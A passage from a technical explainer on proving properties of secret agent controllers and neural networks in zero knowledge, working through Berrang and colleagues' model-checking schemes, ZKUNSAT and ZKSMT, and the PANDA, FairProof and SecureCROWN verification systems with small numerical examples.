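Agentproof reads the workflow it checks, and CaMeLoT reads the plan. A company that treats its workflow as a trade secret could run such a check privately and announce that the agent passed, but a regulator would have to trust the company. Berrang and colleagues designed zero-knowledge model checking for this situation.

The company first obtains a certificate through ordinary model checking. It then commits to its secret controller and publishes the commitment, the certificate, and a proof that the certificate is valid for the committed controller.

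### What the regulator can see

The consent agent, which asks a person before deleting files, is small enough to show the whole procedure. It must never wait forever, a rule written as ¬(F G Wait).

| Public | Secret |
|---|---|
| the five states, and which of them count as waiting | the state or states in which the agent starts |
| the rule, and an automaton for its negation | which of the 25 conceivable transitions the agent has |
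| a rank for every pair of agent state and automaton state | the random numbers inside the commitments |

Five states allow 5 × 5 = 25 transitions, counting those from a state to itself, and the agent has eight of them. The regulator knows the agent has a waiting state called Wait2 but not how the agent enters or leaves it.

### Ranks that can only fall

The automaton recognises runs that break the rule, which are those in which the agent eventually does nothing but wait. It has two states, "watching" and "stuck". In "watching" it accepts anything the agent does. At any step it may move to "stuck", which represents a guess that the agent will wait for ever from then on. Each step it takes in "stuck" while the agent waits is marked. If the agent stops waiting, the guess was wrong and the automaton has no further move. A run therefore breaks the rule exactly when the automaton can take marked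 steps for ever.

The certificate is a ranking function, which gives each pair of agent state and automaton state an upper bound on how many marked steps can still follow.

| Agent state | Rank while watching | Rank while stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 | 3 |
| Wait2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait1 | 3 | 1 |
| Act | 3 | 0 |
| Stop | 3 | 0 |

A valid ranking has to meet three conditions:

1. Every starting pair has a finite rank.
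2. The rank never rises from one step to the next.
3. The rank falls by at least one on every marked step.

Together they rule out an endless wait. The rank starts at 3, never rises and cannot go below zero, so no run contains more than three marked steps.

The same method works for Berrang and colleagues' main example, the 3-way handshake that opens a network connection. One computer sends a request, waits a random time for a reply, and tries again if none comes, up to three times. While it waits, the rank in the second automaton state is 513 − 256 × (attempts already used) + (time left on the timer). Each tick of the timer lowers the rank. A new attempt resets the timer to at most 255 but also subtracts 256 from the rank, so the rank still falls by at least one.

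Ranks can also be infinite, which marks a pair that should never occur. The earlier certificate for the asking rule, the set {Request}, can be rewritten with ranks. While the automaton is in "not yet asked", Request and the two waiting states have rank 0, and Act and Stop have an infinite rank. The first condition then forbids the agent to start in Act or Stop, and the second forbids it to move there directly from Request.

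### Five transitions that must be missing

Each condition has a secret half and a public half. The third, for example, says that if the agent has a certain transition, then the ranks fall along it. Only the company knows whether the agent has the transition, but anyone can compare the ranks. In Berrang and colleagues' method, the regulator therefore lists every transition that would violate the ranking, and the company proves that the agent has none of them.

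For the waiting rule, the list has five entries. In "stuck", Wait2 has rank 2 and may lead only to a state of lower rank, so it cannot lead to Request or back to itself. Wait1 has rank 1, so it cannot lead to Request, Wait2 or itself. The other three agent states add no entries, because the automaton cannot move in "stuck" when the agent is not waiting, and in "watching" no successor has a rank above 3.

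Showing the regulator the transition table and pointing to five empty cells would reveal the table, so the company encodes it as a polynomial instead. Each possible transition has a number, and the polynomial equals 1 at that number if the agent has the transition and 0 if it doesn't.

The five conceivable transitions out of Wait1 are enough to show the mechanism. Number them 1 for Request, 2 for Wait2, 3 for Wait1, 4 for Act and 5 for Stop. The agent has only the last two. Working modulo 23, as in the Schnorr example, this polynomial has the right values:

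p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(16 − 3x)

It is 0 at 1, 2 and 3. At 4 it is 6 × 4 = 24, and at 5 it is 24 × 1 = 24, so both leave a remainder of 1.

A polynomial is zero at 1, 2 and 3 exactly when (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) divides it without remainder. So the company commits to p and to the quotient, 16 − 3x, and the regulator tests whether the quotient times the three public factors gives p, for which one test point is enough. At x = 10, working modulo 23, the public factors multiply to 9 × 8 × 7 = 504, which reduces to 21. The quotient is −14, which reduces to 9, and p(10) is 5. The regulator checks that 21 × 9 = 189 also reduces to 5.

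If Wait1 had a self-loop, p(3) would be 1 and the division would leave a remainder. The two sides would then be different polynomials, whatever quotient the company offered, and two different polynomials can agree at no more points than the higher of their degrees. With only 23 possible points, a cheating company might still pass the check by luck. Real schemes use primes hundreds of bits long, which makes that chance negligible.

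### Who chose the test point

This argument works only if the company does not know the test point when it makes its commitments. If it knew the point was 10, it could cheat easily. With the self-loop included, the polynomial equals 16 at 10. The company would need a number that gives 16 when multiplied by 21, and 15 works because 21 × 15 = 315, which leaves a remainder of 16. It could present 15 as the value of a quotient that does not exist, and the regulator would accept.

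Berrang and colleagues use the KZG (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg) commitment scheme, in which nobody is supposed to know the test point. A setup procedure chooses the point at random and publishes its powers only as exponents of a generator. Anyone can combine these published values to commit to a polynomial's value at the hidden point, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the point from them. An elliptic-curve operation called a pairing lets the regulator check one multiplication between hidden values. The company also adds a random mask to its commitments, as in a Pedersen commitment.

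Somebody has to run the setup and then destroy the test point, and the security proof assumes they did. The usual precaution is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a random number. The test point stays unknown if at least one of them deletes their number, so a cautious regulator can take part itself. The scheme for larger systems, described next, also depends on secret numbers from its setup.

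The proof for this listing scheme is two group elements long, whatever the size of the controller. However, the polynomial covers every pair of states, so doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the company's work. The regulator has to list the forbidden transitions independently, because a company that supplied the list could leave out an inconvenient entry.

### Controllers too large to list

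A consent agent that counted down the 10,000 seconds it gave people to reply would have 10,000 waiting states and 100 million pairs of those states. The second scheme avoids listing them by describing the controller with guarded commands, which are rules of the form "when these conditions hold, change the variables like this". The variables must be whole numbers, and every condition and change must be linear, so a command can add variables or multiply them by constants but cannot multiply one variable by another.

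Suppose the agent checks for a reply every three seconds and lowers its timer t by 3 each time. Writing t′ for the timer after the step, the command includes the inequality

t′ − t ≤ −3

This is secret, since it reveals how often the agent checks. The public certificate uses t as the rank, so a violation would be a step on which the timer did not fall:

t − t′ ≤ 0

The company has to show that no values of t and t′ satisfy both inequalities. Adding them cancels the terms on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −3, which is false, so one addition covers every value of the timer, however large.

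Farkas' lemma, published in 1902, guarantees that such a shortcut exists when the variables can take fractional values. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by some nonnegative number and add them up to reach a contradiction of this form. These multipliers are the witness, and here both are 1. If the company had written its command as 2t′ − 2t ≤ −6, they would be 1 and 2, so the multipliers can reveal something about the command and must also stay secret.

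The company commits to its inequalities and multipliers and proves in zero knowledge that the sum is contradictory. It also needs a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between two limits. Without one, an agent whose timer can go up (t′ − t ≤ 1) could pass. Multiplying both inequalities by −1 and adding them appears to give the contradiction 0 ≤ −1, but this is invalid because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The regulator would not notice the error, because arithmetic modulo a prime has no negative numbers. Modulo 23, for example, the multiplier −1 is 22. In the benchmarks, the range proofs confine every multiplier to between 0 and 2³².

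A rank that can fall forever proves nothing, so the regulator checks that the public ranking function never goes below zero and gives every state exactly one value. An ordinary solver can do both checks because they involve no secret information.

### Folding thousands of proofs into one

Each combination of a guarded command, an automaton transition and a pair of cases in the ranking function produces its own small proof of this kind, which Berrang and colleagues call an obligation. Realistic protocols have thousands of obligations. Proving multiplications of secret numbers takes the most computation, and folding lets the company do that step once for the whole batch.

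Take two obligations, one claiming that a₁ × b₁ = c₁ and the other that a₂ × b₂ = c₂. The company adds them together with a random weight r, which it computes by hashing its commitments and so cannot choose in advance. The product of the sums is

(a₁ + r a₂)(b₁ + r b₂) = a₁b₁ + r(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) + r² a₂b₂

The middle term combines the two obligations. The company commits to it before learning r, and the regulator includes it in the comparison. If either claim is false, the two sides of the comparison are equal for only a few values of r.

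With three obligations and the weights 1, r and r², the second obligation's product and the term that mixes the first and third would both have the factor r². A dishonest company could then overstate the product by 5, understate the mixed term by 5, and pass for every r. The scheme avoids this by using powers of r with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on, in which no number is exactly halfway between two others.

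Range proofs have to cover the individual multipliers, because a folded multiplier looks like a random number and its size doesn't show whether any of the originals were negative.

### Network protocols, not agents

Berrang and colleagues tested both schemes on three kinds of system, each with its own rule. The handshake could never wait forever, a device requesting a network address under DHCP had to either get it or give up, and a scheduler shared by several processes had to eventually run each one. The table gives a selection, with state counts calculated from the powers of two in the paper. The time limit was two hours on a machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory.

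| System | States | Listing scheme | Symbolic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake, short delays | about 390 | 14 s to list, 2 s to prove, under 1 s to check | 1 min to prove, 10 s to check |
| Handshake, longer delays | about 6,200 | 65 min to list, then out of memory | 1 min to prove, 10 s to check |
| DHCP, short waits | about 3,600 | 31 min to list, 1 min to prove, 38 s to check | 25 min to prove, 3 min to check |
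| DHCP, very long waits | about 1.96 million | not run | 25 min to prove, 3 min to check |
| Scheduler, five processes | about 1,200 | 33 min to list, 12 s to prove, 3 s to check | out of memory |

The two DHCP rows have the same symbolic times because longer waits change a constant in the commands and leave the number of obligations at 2,847. The scheduler has only about 1,200 states, but its rules produce 38,427 obligations, and folding them all at once requires about 1.5 billion pairwise products. Folding in smaller batches would reduce the number of products but require more separate proofs.

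None of these systems is an AI agent, and their rules are not ethical ones. All the rules are liveness properties, so the tests did not include a prohibition such as the asking rule, although the method covers it. The results still indicate what size of system the method could handle. The listing scheme took 20 milliseconds to prove a 32-state handshake and another 20 to check the proof. Agentproof's workflows had 5 to 12 steps, so the scheme should easily handle a secret payment workflow of that kind. The humanoid robot's governor has 1.7 million states, far too many to list. The symbolic scheme could handle it only if someone rewrote the governor's comparisons as linear commands and found a ranking function. Even then, feasibility would depend on the number of obligations.

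### What the certificate gives away

The commitment and the proof reveal nothing about the controller, but the public rule and certificate can. Berrang and colleagues leave it to the user to choose a rule and certificate that do not reveal too much. In the worst case, the two together determine the controller completely, and cryptography cannot prevent this.

The consent agent comes surprisingly close to this. If every state has at least one successor, the regulator learns that Wait1 leads only to Act, Stop or both. Across all five states, 625,611 transition tables fit the certificate. A second proof about the same agent, which certifies the asking rule, reduces that number to 141,267.

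The company can reveal less by choosing its ranks well. Request doesn't need rank 3 in "stuck", because the automaton cannot move there once the agent stops waiting. With rank 0, the certificate still proves the rule but no longer forbids transitions from the waiting states back to Request. Only three transitions are now on the list, and over 3.1 million tables fit. The list of states also reveals information, since two waiting states suggest a wait of at most two steps. A company could declare ten waiting states and use only two, although the proof would then take more computation. Such tricks depend on the case, and finding a systematic way to design certificates that reveal little remains an open problem.

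The zero-knowledge guarantee also assumes that the regulator follows the protocol, and it covers only the published messages. If the time a company takes to produce a certificate depends on the controller, an observer who measures that time may learn something about the controller.

### Obedient agents without a certificate

A finite controller that obeys its rule always has a ranking function, because the longest wait still possible from each state serves as one. In the prototype, the user must still write this function by hand, and software finds only the Farkas multipliers.

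A controller with infinitely many states can obey a rule and still have no ranking function of this kind. For example, an agent might pick any whole number, with no upper limit, and wait that many seconds. Every wait ends, but the rank of the starting state would have to be larger than every possible waiting time, and no number is. The developer can solve this by setting a maximum wait, which most people would want anyway.

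The symbolic scheme can also fail to prove that inequalities have no whole-number solution, because Farkas' lemma guarantees a contradiction only when they have no fractional solution either. No whole number satisfies both 2x ≤ 1 and 2x ≥ 1, but one half does, so the company cannot derive a contradiction from them. The company also cannot complete the proof if the multipliers it needs exceed the range proof's limit.

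In these cases, a regulator cannot tell an honest company from one that has something to hide. Requiring the proof for a licence burdens honest companies whose controllers do not suit the method. They may have to simplify a controller to prove that it obeys the rule.

### Proofs about secret formulas

Other cryptographers used logic to reach similar goals. One can often write "this program reaches a bad state" as a formula and show that no assignment of values makes it true. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presented ZKUNSAT, a protocol that proves no such assignment exists without revealing the argument.

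The argument uses a single rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". Suppose a formula contains the statements "the agent acted", "the agent did not act or it had asked", and "the agent had not asked". The first two give "the agent had asked", which contradicts the third. ZKUNSAT represents each statement as a polynomial with one root for each of the statement's parts, so checking a step means checking whether one polynomial divides another. The regulator learns how many steps the argument has and how long its longest statement is.

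Luo and colleagues used ZKUNSAT to verify Linux and Windows device drivers, each in under five minutes. They first replaced every loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so the proofs cover only runs that stay within that number. Zero-knowledge model checking has no such limit and can prove statements about infinite runs. The largest proof ZKUNSAT completed took about three hours, and one with 600,000 steps ran out of memory.

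Boolean formulas are clumsy for arithmetic, so *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, adds rules for whole numbers and equality, including a version of Farkas' lemma. Each program-correctness formula in their test set took at most 39 seconds, and a proof with 200,000 steps took about three hours. On a six-step proof, ZKSMT's specialised design needed two seconds, while general-purpose software that can run any program in zero knowledge needed almost two hours. Part of that speed comes from revealing how often the proof uses each rule of inference. A third system, zkPi, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024), hides proofs written in Lean, the language that Lean4Agent uses for workflows. It accepts richer mathematics than ZKSMT, which concentrates on large proofs in areas such as integer arithmetic.

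Luo and colleagues write that their protocol, ZKUNSAT, applies directly to a secret, committed formula, and Luick and colleagues say that ZKSMT hides the formula too. Two later papers understate this. Berrang and colleagues say that all three earlier systems prove public statements with secret proofs, whereas in their own work the statement itself has secret parts. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026), which concerns chip designs, also describes ZKUNSAT as a method for public formulas.

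The earlier systems don't prove that the hidden formula describes the hidden program, so a company could submit a formula about a different, harmless program and give a valid proof of it. *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving*, the abstract of a talk on this line of research, splits the task into translating the secret program faithfully and proving that the resulting formula implies the specification. ZKUNSAT does the second. Zero-knowledge model checking avoids the translation because its proof obligations refer directly to the committed transitions or commands, but the company has to write its controller in that form.

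### When the rule is secret as well

A regulator may want to keep its tests confidential so that companies cannot tune their agents to pass them. With zero-knowledge model checking, the company needs the rule to build a certificate, but secure multi-party computation can keep the rule private. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (2026) describes how Alice, who holds private data x, and Bob, who holds private data y, exchange messages until they learn f(x, y) and nothing else. Here x could be the agent, y the rule, and f the verdict of a model checker. Any function computable in polynomial time can in principle be evaluated this way.

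Judson, Luo and colleagues applied the idea to model checking for computation tree logic in 2020. More recent work checks single runs instead of whole models. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) takes the formula as an input and calculates how close a run came to breaking it. In its experiments, tests guided by this private calculation found bugs at the same rate as ordinary tests. But tests of single runs can miss a rare path.

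Multi-party computation also requires the company and the regulator to take part at the same time, and its result convinces only them. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that an insurer or a foreign regulator can check years later. Under the definition, Alice can still enter a different agent from the one she sells. To rule this out, she would have to commit to her agent first and prove that she used the committed one.

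### The committed model and the running program

A commitment fixes the model but does not show that the deployed program behaves like it. A company could commit to a model of an agent that waits for consent before deleting files, then ship an agent that deletes them immediately.

The company would not even have to invent a plausible agent, because the proof shows only that certain transitions are missing. It could commit to an agent with no transitions at all and pass, since the polynomial that is zero everywhere is also zero at the five forbidden points. Such an agent breaks no rule because it has no runs. The commitment hides the polynomial, so the regulator would not notice. Bremner and colleagues guarded against the same problem by checking that their robot's governor eventually chooses a task. The company could use the same kind of commitment to prove that a particular transition exists,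 such as the one from Request to Wait2, but it would have to disclose that transition.

After deployment, the regulator can use the public list of forbidden transitions as a partial check. If the agent's log records a move from Wait1 to Wait1, the regulator can tell that the running program is not the committed model without learning anything else. The regulator can't detect any other discrepancy until the company opens the commitment by revealing the transitions and the random numbers. An accident investigator with the power to demand this could compare the whole log with the table, provided that the log records the same states as the model and nobody has tampered with it.

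A proof before deployment would have to connect the secret model to the actual software. Luick and colleagues describe what this would take for conventional programs, using the example of cryptographic modules, which auditors must inspect before the United States government may use them. The vendor would publish the executable file and prove three things in zero knowledge: that it has source code meeting the specification, that its proof of this is valid, and that the source code behaves exactly like the published file. ZKSMT handles the second, but the third would require proofs about compilers, which Luick and colleagues leave to future work. Berrang and colleagues also leave open how committing before or after the proof affects security.

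## A private neural network proved robust and fair

Zero-knowledge model checking needs a controller that a company can write down as a table of transitions or a list of linear commands. A trained neural network has no such description, because it computes each answer from thousands or millions of numbers, called weights. The workflow checkers avoided this problem by assuming the network could return any answer. But if the network itself decides who gets a loan, the ethical constraint applies to its answers, so a proof has to account for the weights.

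*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving properties of a neural network while keeping its weights secret. Its example is a hospital whose network rates patients' risk from reported symptoms. Prospective users need assurance about the network's answers, but the hospital can't publish the weights because they may reveal information about the patients in its training data.

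### Robustness and fairness as formulas

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of several classes. It computes a number for each class and picks the class with the highest number.

Local robustness means that small changes to a particular input do not change the class. Let x₀ be the input, c its class and ε the largest change allowed in any one coordinate. The network is locally robust at x₀ if, for every other class t,

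f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every x within ε of x₀

where f_c(x) is the number that the network computes for class c. For the hospital, this could mean that a typo in the symptoms does not change a patient's risk level. It does not mean that the risk level is right. A network that rates every patient as low-risk is perfectly robust.

Zhong and colleagues describe fairness as the requirement that characteristics such as race and gender should not affect the output, but they give no formula for it. They compare PANDA with an earlier system that has one. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, separate an applicant's sensitive features from the others. Their network is fair at an applicant x* with radius ε if

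distance(x, x*) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*)

where f is the network's decision and the distance ignores the sensitive features. A man and a woman with nearly the same income and debts must therefore get the same decision. This property is called local individual fairness.

Robustness proofs can establish fairness. A lender could prove that the network approves everyone whose data is close to that of an applicant recorded as a woman, then prove the same for that applicant recorded as a man. Both proofs must be for the same output class.

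### CROWN on two hidden units

There are infinitely many inputs within ε of x₀, so nobody can test them all. CROWN, an algorithm that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, replaces each curved or bent function in the network with two straight lines, one above it and one below, because the worst case of a straight line is easy to find.

A toy loan network shows how this works. Its only input, x, is the applicant's income, scaled so that 0 is average. Its two hidden units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

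- z₁ = x and h₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x − 1 and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The score is the "approve" number minus the "reject" number, so a positive score means approval. For an applicant with x₀ = 1, setting ε = 1 makes x run from 0 to 2.

1. **Bound each unit's input.** Here z₁ lies between 0 and 2, and z₂ between −1 and 1.
2. **Choose the lines.** Since z₁ is never negative, h₁ = z₁ exactly. For h₂, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.5. The lower line is either h₂ ≥ 0 or h₂ ≥ z₂.
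3. **Work backwards from the score.** A lower bound on the score needs a lower line for h₁, which the network adds, and an upper line for h₂, which it subtracts. So the score is at least z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 0.5) + 0.5. Substituting x for z₁ and x − 1 for z₂ turns this into 0.5x + 0.5.
4. **Find the worst case.** The smallest value of 0.5x + 0.5 between 0 and 2 is 0.5, at x = 0.

The bound is positive, so the network approves every applicant in the range.

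A cruder method would skip the backward pass and combine the extreme values of h₁ and h₂. Since h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 1, it would show only that the score is at least −0.5, which is too low to prove the result. But h₁ is 0 only for an income of 0, and h₂ is 1 only for an income of 2, so no applicant has both values. The backward pass accounts for this because it keeps x in the formula until the last step.

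In a deeper network, CROWN works through the layers in order. At each layer, it computes bounds with a backward pass to the input, then uses them to set the lines for the next layer. With m layers of n units each, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

### Searching outside the proof

The company first runs CROWN on its own computer, outside any proof. It then commits to the weights and every intermediate number, and proves in zero knowledge that these numbers are consistent with each other. One kind of proof covers the matrix multiplications. Another shows that a secret pair, such as the input and output of a ReLU, occurs in a public table.

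The company only has to prove that the lines are valid, not how it found them. This is easy for ReLU. The curve bends upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends of an interval cannot fall below it in between. The lower line must pass through the origin with a slope a that satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1.

Some networks instead use smooth, S-shaped functions such as tanh. For these, CROWN often needs a line that passes through one end of the curve and touches it further along. No simple formula gives that line, so the algorithm estimates it in repeated steps. A proof of the whole search would have to cover every step.

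Checking a finished line takes only four points. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at most twice. Take tanh between −1.5 and 1.5 with the upper line 0.69z + 0.14:

| Point | Reason for checking it | tanh | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | left end | −0.905 | −0.895 |
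| −0.628 | same slope | −0.557 | −0.293 |
| 0.628 | same slope | 0.557 | 0.573 |
| 1.5 | right end | 0.905 | 1.175 |

The line is higher at all four points, so it is higher everywhere in the interval.

A point of equal slope can also lie outside the interval, where it does not matter. The company can't reveal whether a point is outside, because the interval depends on the secret weights. For the right-hand point r, the company instead proves that (the right end of the interval minus r) times (the height of the line above the curve at r) is not negative. If r is inside the interval, the first factor is positive, so the line cannot be below the curve at r. If r is outside, the first factor is negative, and Zhong and colleagues prove that for CROWN's lines the second is then negative or zero. The check passes in both cases and does not reveal where r is.

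The search for points of equal slope took 0.6 milliseconds in the tanh network the researchers profiled, which had 1,024 units per hidden layer. Total proving time was more than three minutes, most of it spent on table lookups. Keeping the search out of the proof helps because even a short calculation takes much more computation when a company has to prove each step.

### From 100 parameters to 2.9 million

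Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on several smaller ones. Each proof ran on one processor core.

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2.9 million parameters, ReLU | 226 s | 10 s | 17 MB |
| Digits, 2.9 million parameters, tanh | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB |
| Risk level of medical queries | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
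| Actions of a lunar robot | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| FairProof's income network | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |

The largest case takes about 5 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to check, according to the paper. CROWN alone, with full access to the weights, takes less than half a second on the same networks.

FairProof handled networks with about 100 parameters, some 29,000 times fewer. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. FairProof starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards, nearest faces first, until it reaches a decision boundary. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. On its own income network, FairProof took 66 seconds to produce a proof, about twice as long as PANDA, but its proof was much smaller and faster to check. On a digit network with 20 hidden units, preparation took 32 minutes. Four of five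 proofs then exceeded a one-hour limit, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes.

PANDA's large networks, including the digit recognition network with 2.9 million parameters, were tested only for robustness. The study's only fairness benchmark is the income network, on which PANDA ran a single test, so the comparison of sizes doesn't show that PANDA can prove fairness for larger networks.

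The software that produced these times also does not keep the weights secret, because the researchers simplified it by using versions of the protocols without the zero-knowledge property. They estimate that the private versions would increase the proving time by a small constant factor, and they warn against using this software to protect a confidential network. Even the private design reveals the number and size of the layers, though a company could add dummy layers to disguise them.

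### One region at a time

Each proof covers one input and those close to it. A digit image has 784 pixels. If each pixel ranges from 0 to 1 and each proof covers a width of 0.1 per pixel, covering every possible image would take 10⁷⁸⁴ proofs. Most of those images would be noise, but no company could cover even the realistic ones.

A company could therefore look for applicants whose decisions are easy to certify and publish only those proofs. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this risk of selective presentation. A regulator can prevent it by drawing realistic cases at random after the company has committed to its weights. This is a form of testing and has the same statistical limits as the 3,000 clean runs of the payment agent, but each test covers a whole region instead of a single input. At 226 seconds each, 3,000 proofs would take about eight days on one core.

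The regulator cannot demand that every possible applicant pass the robustness check, because only a network that gives everyone the same decision would meet that demand. A network that approves some incomes and rejects others has a boundary between them. Applicants just above and just below the boundary get different decisions, so for any positive ε some applicants must fail the check.

Someone also has to show that ε captures the changes that matter. A network that processes text first turns it into numbers, and replacing a word with a synonym may change those numbers by more than ε. The proof would then be correct but would not cover that replacement.

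### Bounds that are too loose

CROWN can fail to certify a property that holds. In the loan example, let ε = 2, so that income runs from −1 to 3. The network still approves everyone, with a lowest score of 0.5. However, z₁ now lies between −1 and 3, and z₂ between −2 and 2, so CROWN has to bound both units with lines. It uses h₁ ≥ z₁ and h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. The backward pass then gives 0.5x as a lower bound on the score. This bound is −0.5 at x = −1, so the check fails.

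Of 100 properties for each network, CROWN certified 54 for the medical queries, 18 for the lunar robot and only 3 for a network that distinguishes human-written from machine-written text. PANDA cannot prove the others. Some may be real violations, and others may hold but need tighter bounds, but a failed check does not distinguish between the two.

A better lower line for the ReLU sometimes solves the problem. With h₁ ≥ 0.5z₁, the lower bound on the score rises to 0, which is just enough under PANDA's definition. The design permits any slope between 0 and 1, and the company can again search for a good one outside the proof.

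Splitting the income range at 0 gives an exact answer. For incomes from −1 to 0, both units output 0 and the score is 0.5. For incomes from 0 to 3, the first unit is exact and the bound becomes x/3 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. However, each further unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given linear property. Checking a proposed input is easy, but finding one that breaks the property, or showing that none exists, is as hard as solving arbitrary logical puzzles, because a network can encode any such puzzle. PANDA is fast because it leaves some questions unanswered.

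### Integers in place of real numbers

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA multiplies each value by a scaling factor and rounds the results down during the calculation. Rounding down is safe for a lower bound but not for an upper bound. Suppose CROWN calculates that the number for "reject" exceeds the number for "approve" by at most 0.07. The check should pass only if this bound is at most 0. With a scaling factor of 10, 0.07 becomes 0.7, which rounds down to 0, so the check wrongly passes.

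Real scaling factors are much larger, so the errors are smaller. On the digit networks, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3 per cent on average. The difference was 12.6 per cent on FairProof's income network, where the researchers used less precise numbers. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the differences as single-digit percentages.

PANDA confirmed every property that CROWN had certified. Zhong and colleagues tested it only on those properties, so the experiment could reveal false rejections but not false acceptances. They state that they have not proved the rounding sound. A valid proof therefore shows that the rounded numbers satisfy the checks, but it establishes the network's robustness only if the rounding errors are small enough. The researchers report that Azkaban, another recent system, bounds these errors but is slower and produces larger proofs.

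### When the input is secret too

PANDA's public statement includes the input x₀, which for the hospital's network could be a patient's record. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with SecureCROWN, which runs CROWN as a secure two-party computation between the network's owner and the input's owner.

Each party splits each of its numbers into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other party. Modulo 23, for example, 7 could be split into 18 and 12, because their sum, 30, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. To add two secret numbers, each party adds the shares it holds. To multiply them, the parties exchange messages and use random numbers that a trusted dealer prepared in advance.

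CROWN's choice of lines is awkward here because it depends on whether a unit's input can be negative, which neither party may learn. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on that input, Song and colleagues replace the choice with one formula:

slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l))

The parties also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. For bounds of −2 and 2 the slope is 0.5, for bounds of 1 and 3 it is 1, and for bounds of −3 and −1 it is 0. The parties do the same arithmetic in every case. SecureCROWN also uses this slope for the lower line, which would raise the failed bound in the wider loan example from −0.5 to −0.25, still too low to pass.

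SecureCROWN gave the same verdicts as ordinary CROWN on all eight networks tested, in 0.1 to 200 seconds. The largest network needed 604 megabytes of messages and 31 gigabytes of prepared random data. Many verdicts were inconclusive. With changes of up to 0.015 per pixel, a seven-layer digit network was provably robust on 30 images, and the verdict was "unknown" for the other 69. With changes of up to 0.1, the verdict was "unknown" for all 99.

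The privacy guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that the dealer colludes with neither. This may suit a hospital and a supplier that trust each other, but it suits a regulator less well because a dishonest company could depart from the protocol to get a better result. Only the party with the input learns the verdict, and, as with other multi-party computations, it has no proof to show anyone else.

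### A fairness certificate that can miss discrimination

FairProof issues a certificate with each decision. A bank commits to its network before deployment, and each customer then receives a decision, a fairness radius and a proof that both came from the committed network. This assures customers that the bank uses the same network for everyone, but it doesn't show a regulator before deployment whether the network is fair. On a German credit dataset, each certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. As Yadav and colleagues expected, networks trained in a way that tends to make them less fair had smaller radii.

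To calculate the radius, FairProof fixes the sensitive feature at each possible value in turn, finds the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and reports the smallest distance. Yadav and colleagues describe this as equivalent to their definition of fairness, but that holds only if the applicant would receive the same decision for every value of the sensitive feature, and the printed algorithm does not compare those decisions.

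The loan network shows why this matters if we add an input g, which is 0 for men and 1 for women, and let z₂ = x − 1 + 3g. The network still approves all men. For a woman with x = 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 3, so the score is −1.5 and the network rejects her. Among women, it approves only those with incomes below −1.5. The nearest boundary is therefore 2.5 away for women, and there is none for men, so the smallest distance is 2.5. This is a large radius, but the network treats a man and a woman with the same income differently, so no radius is small enough to make it fair under the definition.

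Proving the decision for every value of the sensitive feature and checking that the decisions match would fix this. If both proofs in a PANDA pair had to prove the decision "approve", the check would be automatic, because the proof for women would fail.

Even a correct certificate can miss indirect discrimination. A network might ignore gender but penalise part-time work, which is more common among women in many countries. If a part-time and a full-time applicant differ by more than ε, the definition does not require equal treatment. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a domain expert choose the distance measure. That choice would determine which people count as similar, and therefore much of what "fair" means.

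### Fairness between groups

Other systems compare outcomes across whole groups, which can reveal indirect discrimination. *OATH* (2024) lets a service prove that its network treats demographic groups equitably. Clients exchange only slightly more data than usual to get answers, and a later audit verifies roughly the same number of those answers however large the service grows. The method works with any score-based classifier whose outputs can be proved in zero knowledge, and it scales to networks with tens of millions of parameters. *FairZK* (2025) reports generating proofs 96 to 161 times faster than *OATH* for logistic regression models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

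Zhong and colleagues consider such group guarantees weaker than local ones, but neither implies the other. A lender could refuse equal shares of men and women and still reject a woman it would have approved had she been a man. It could also refuse far more women than men while ignoring gender entirely.

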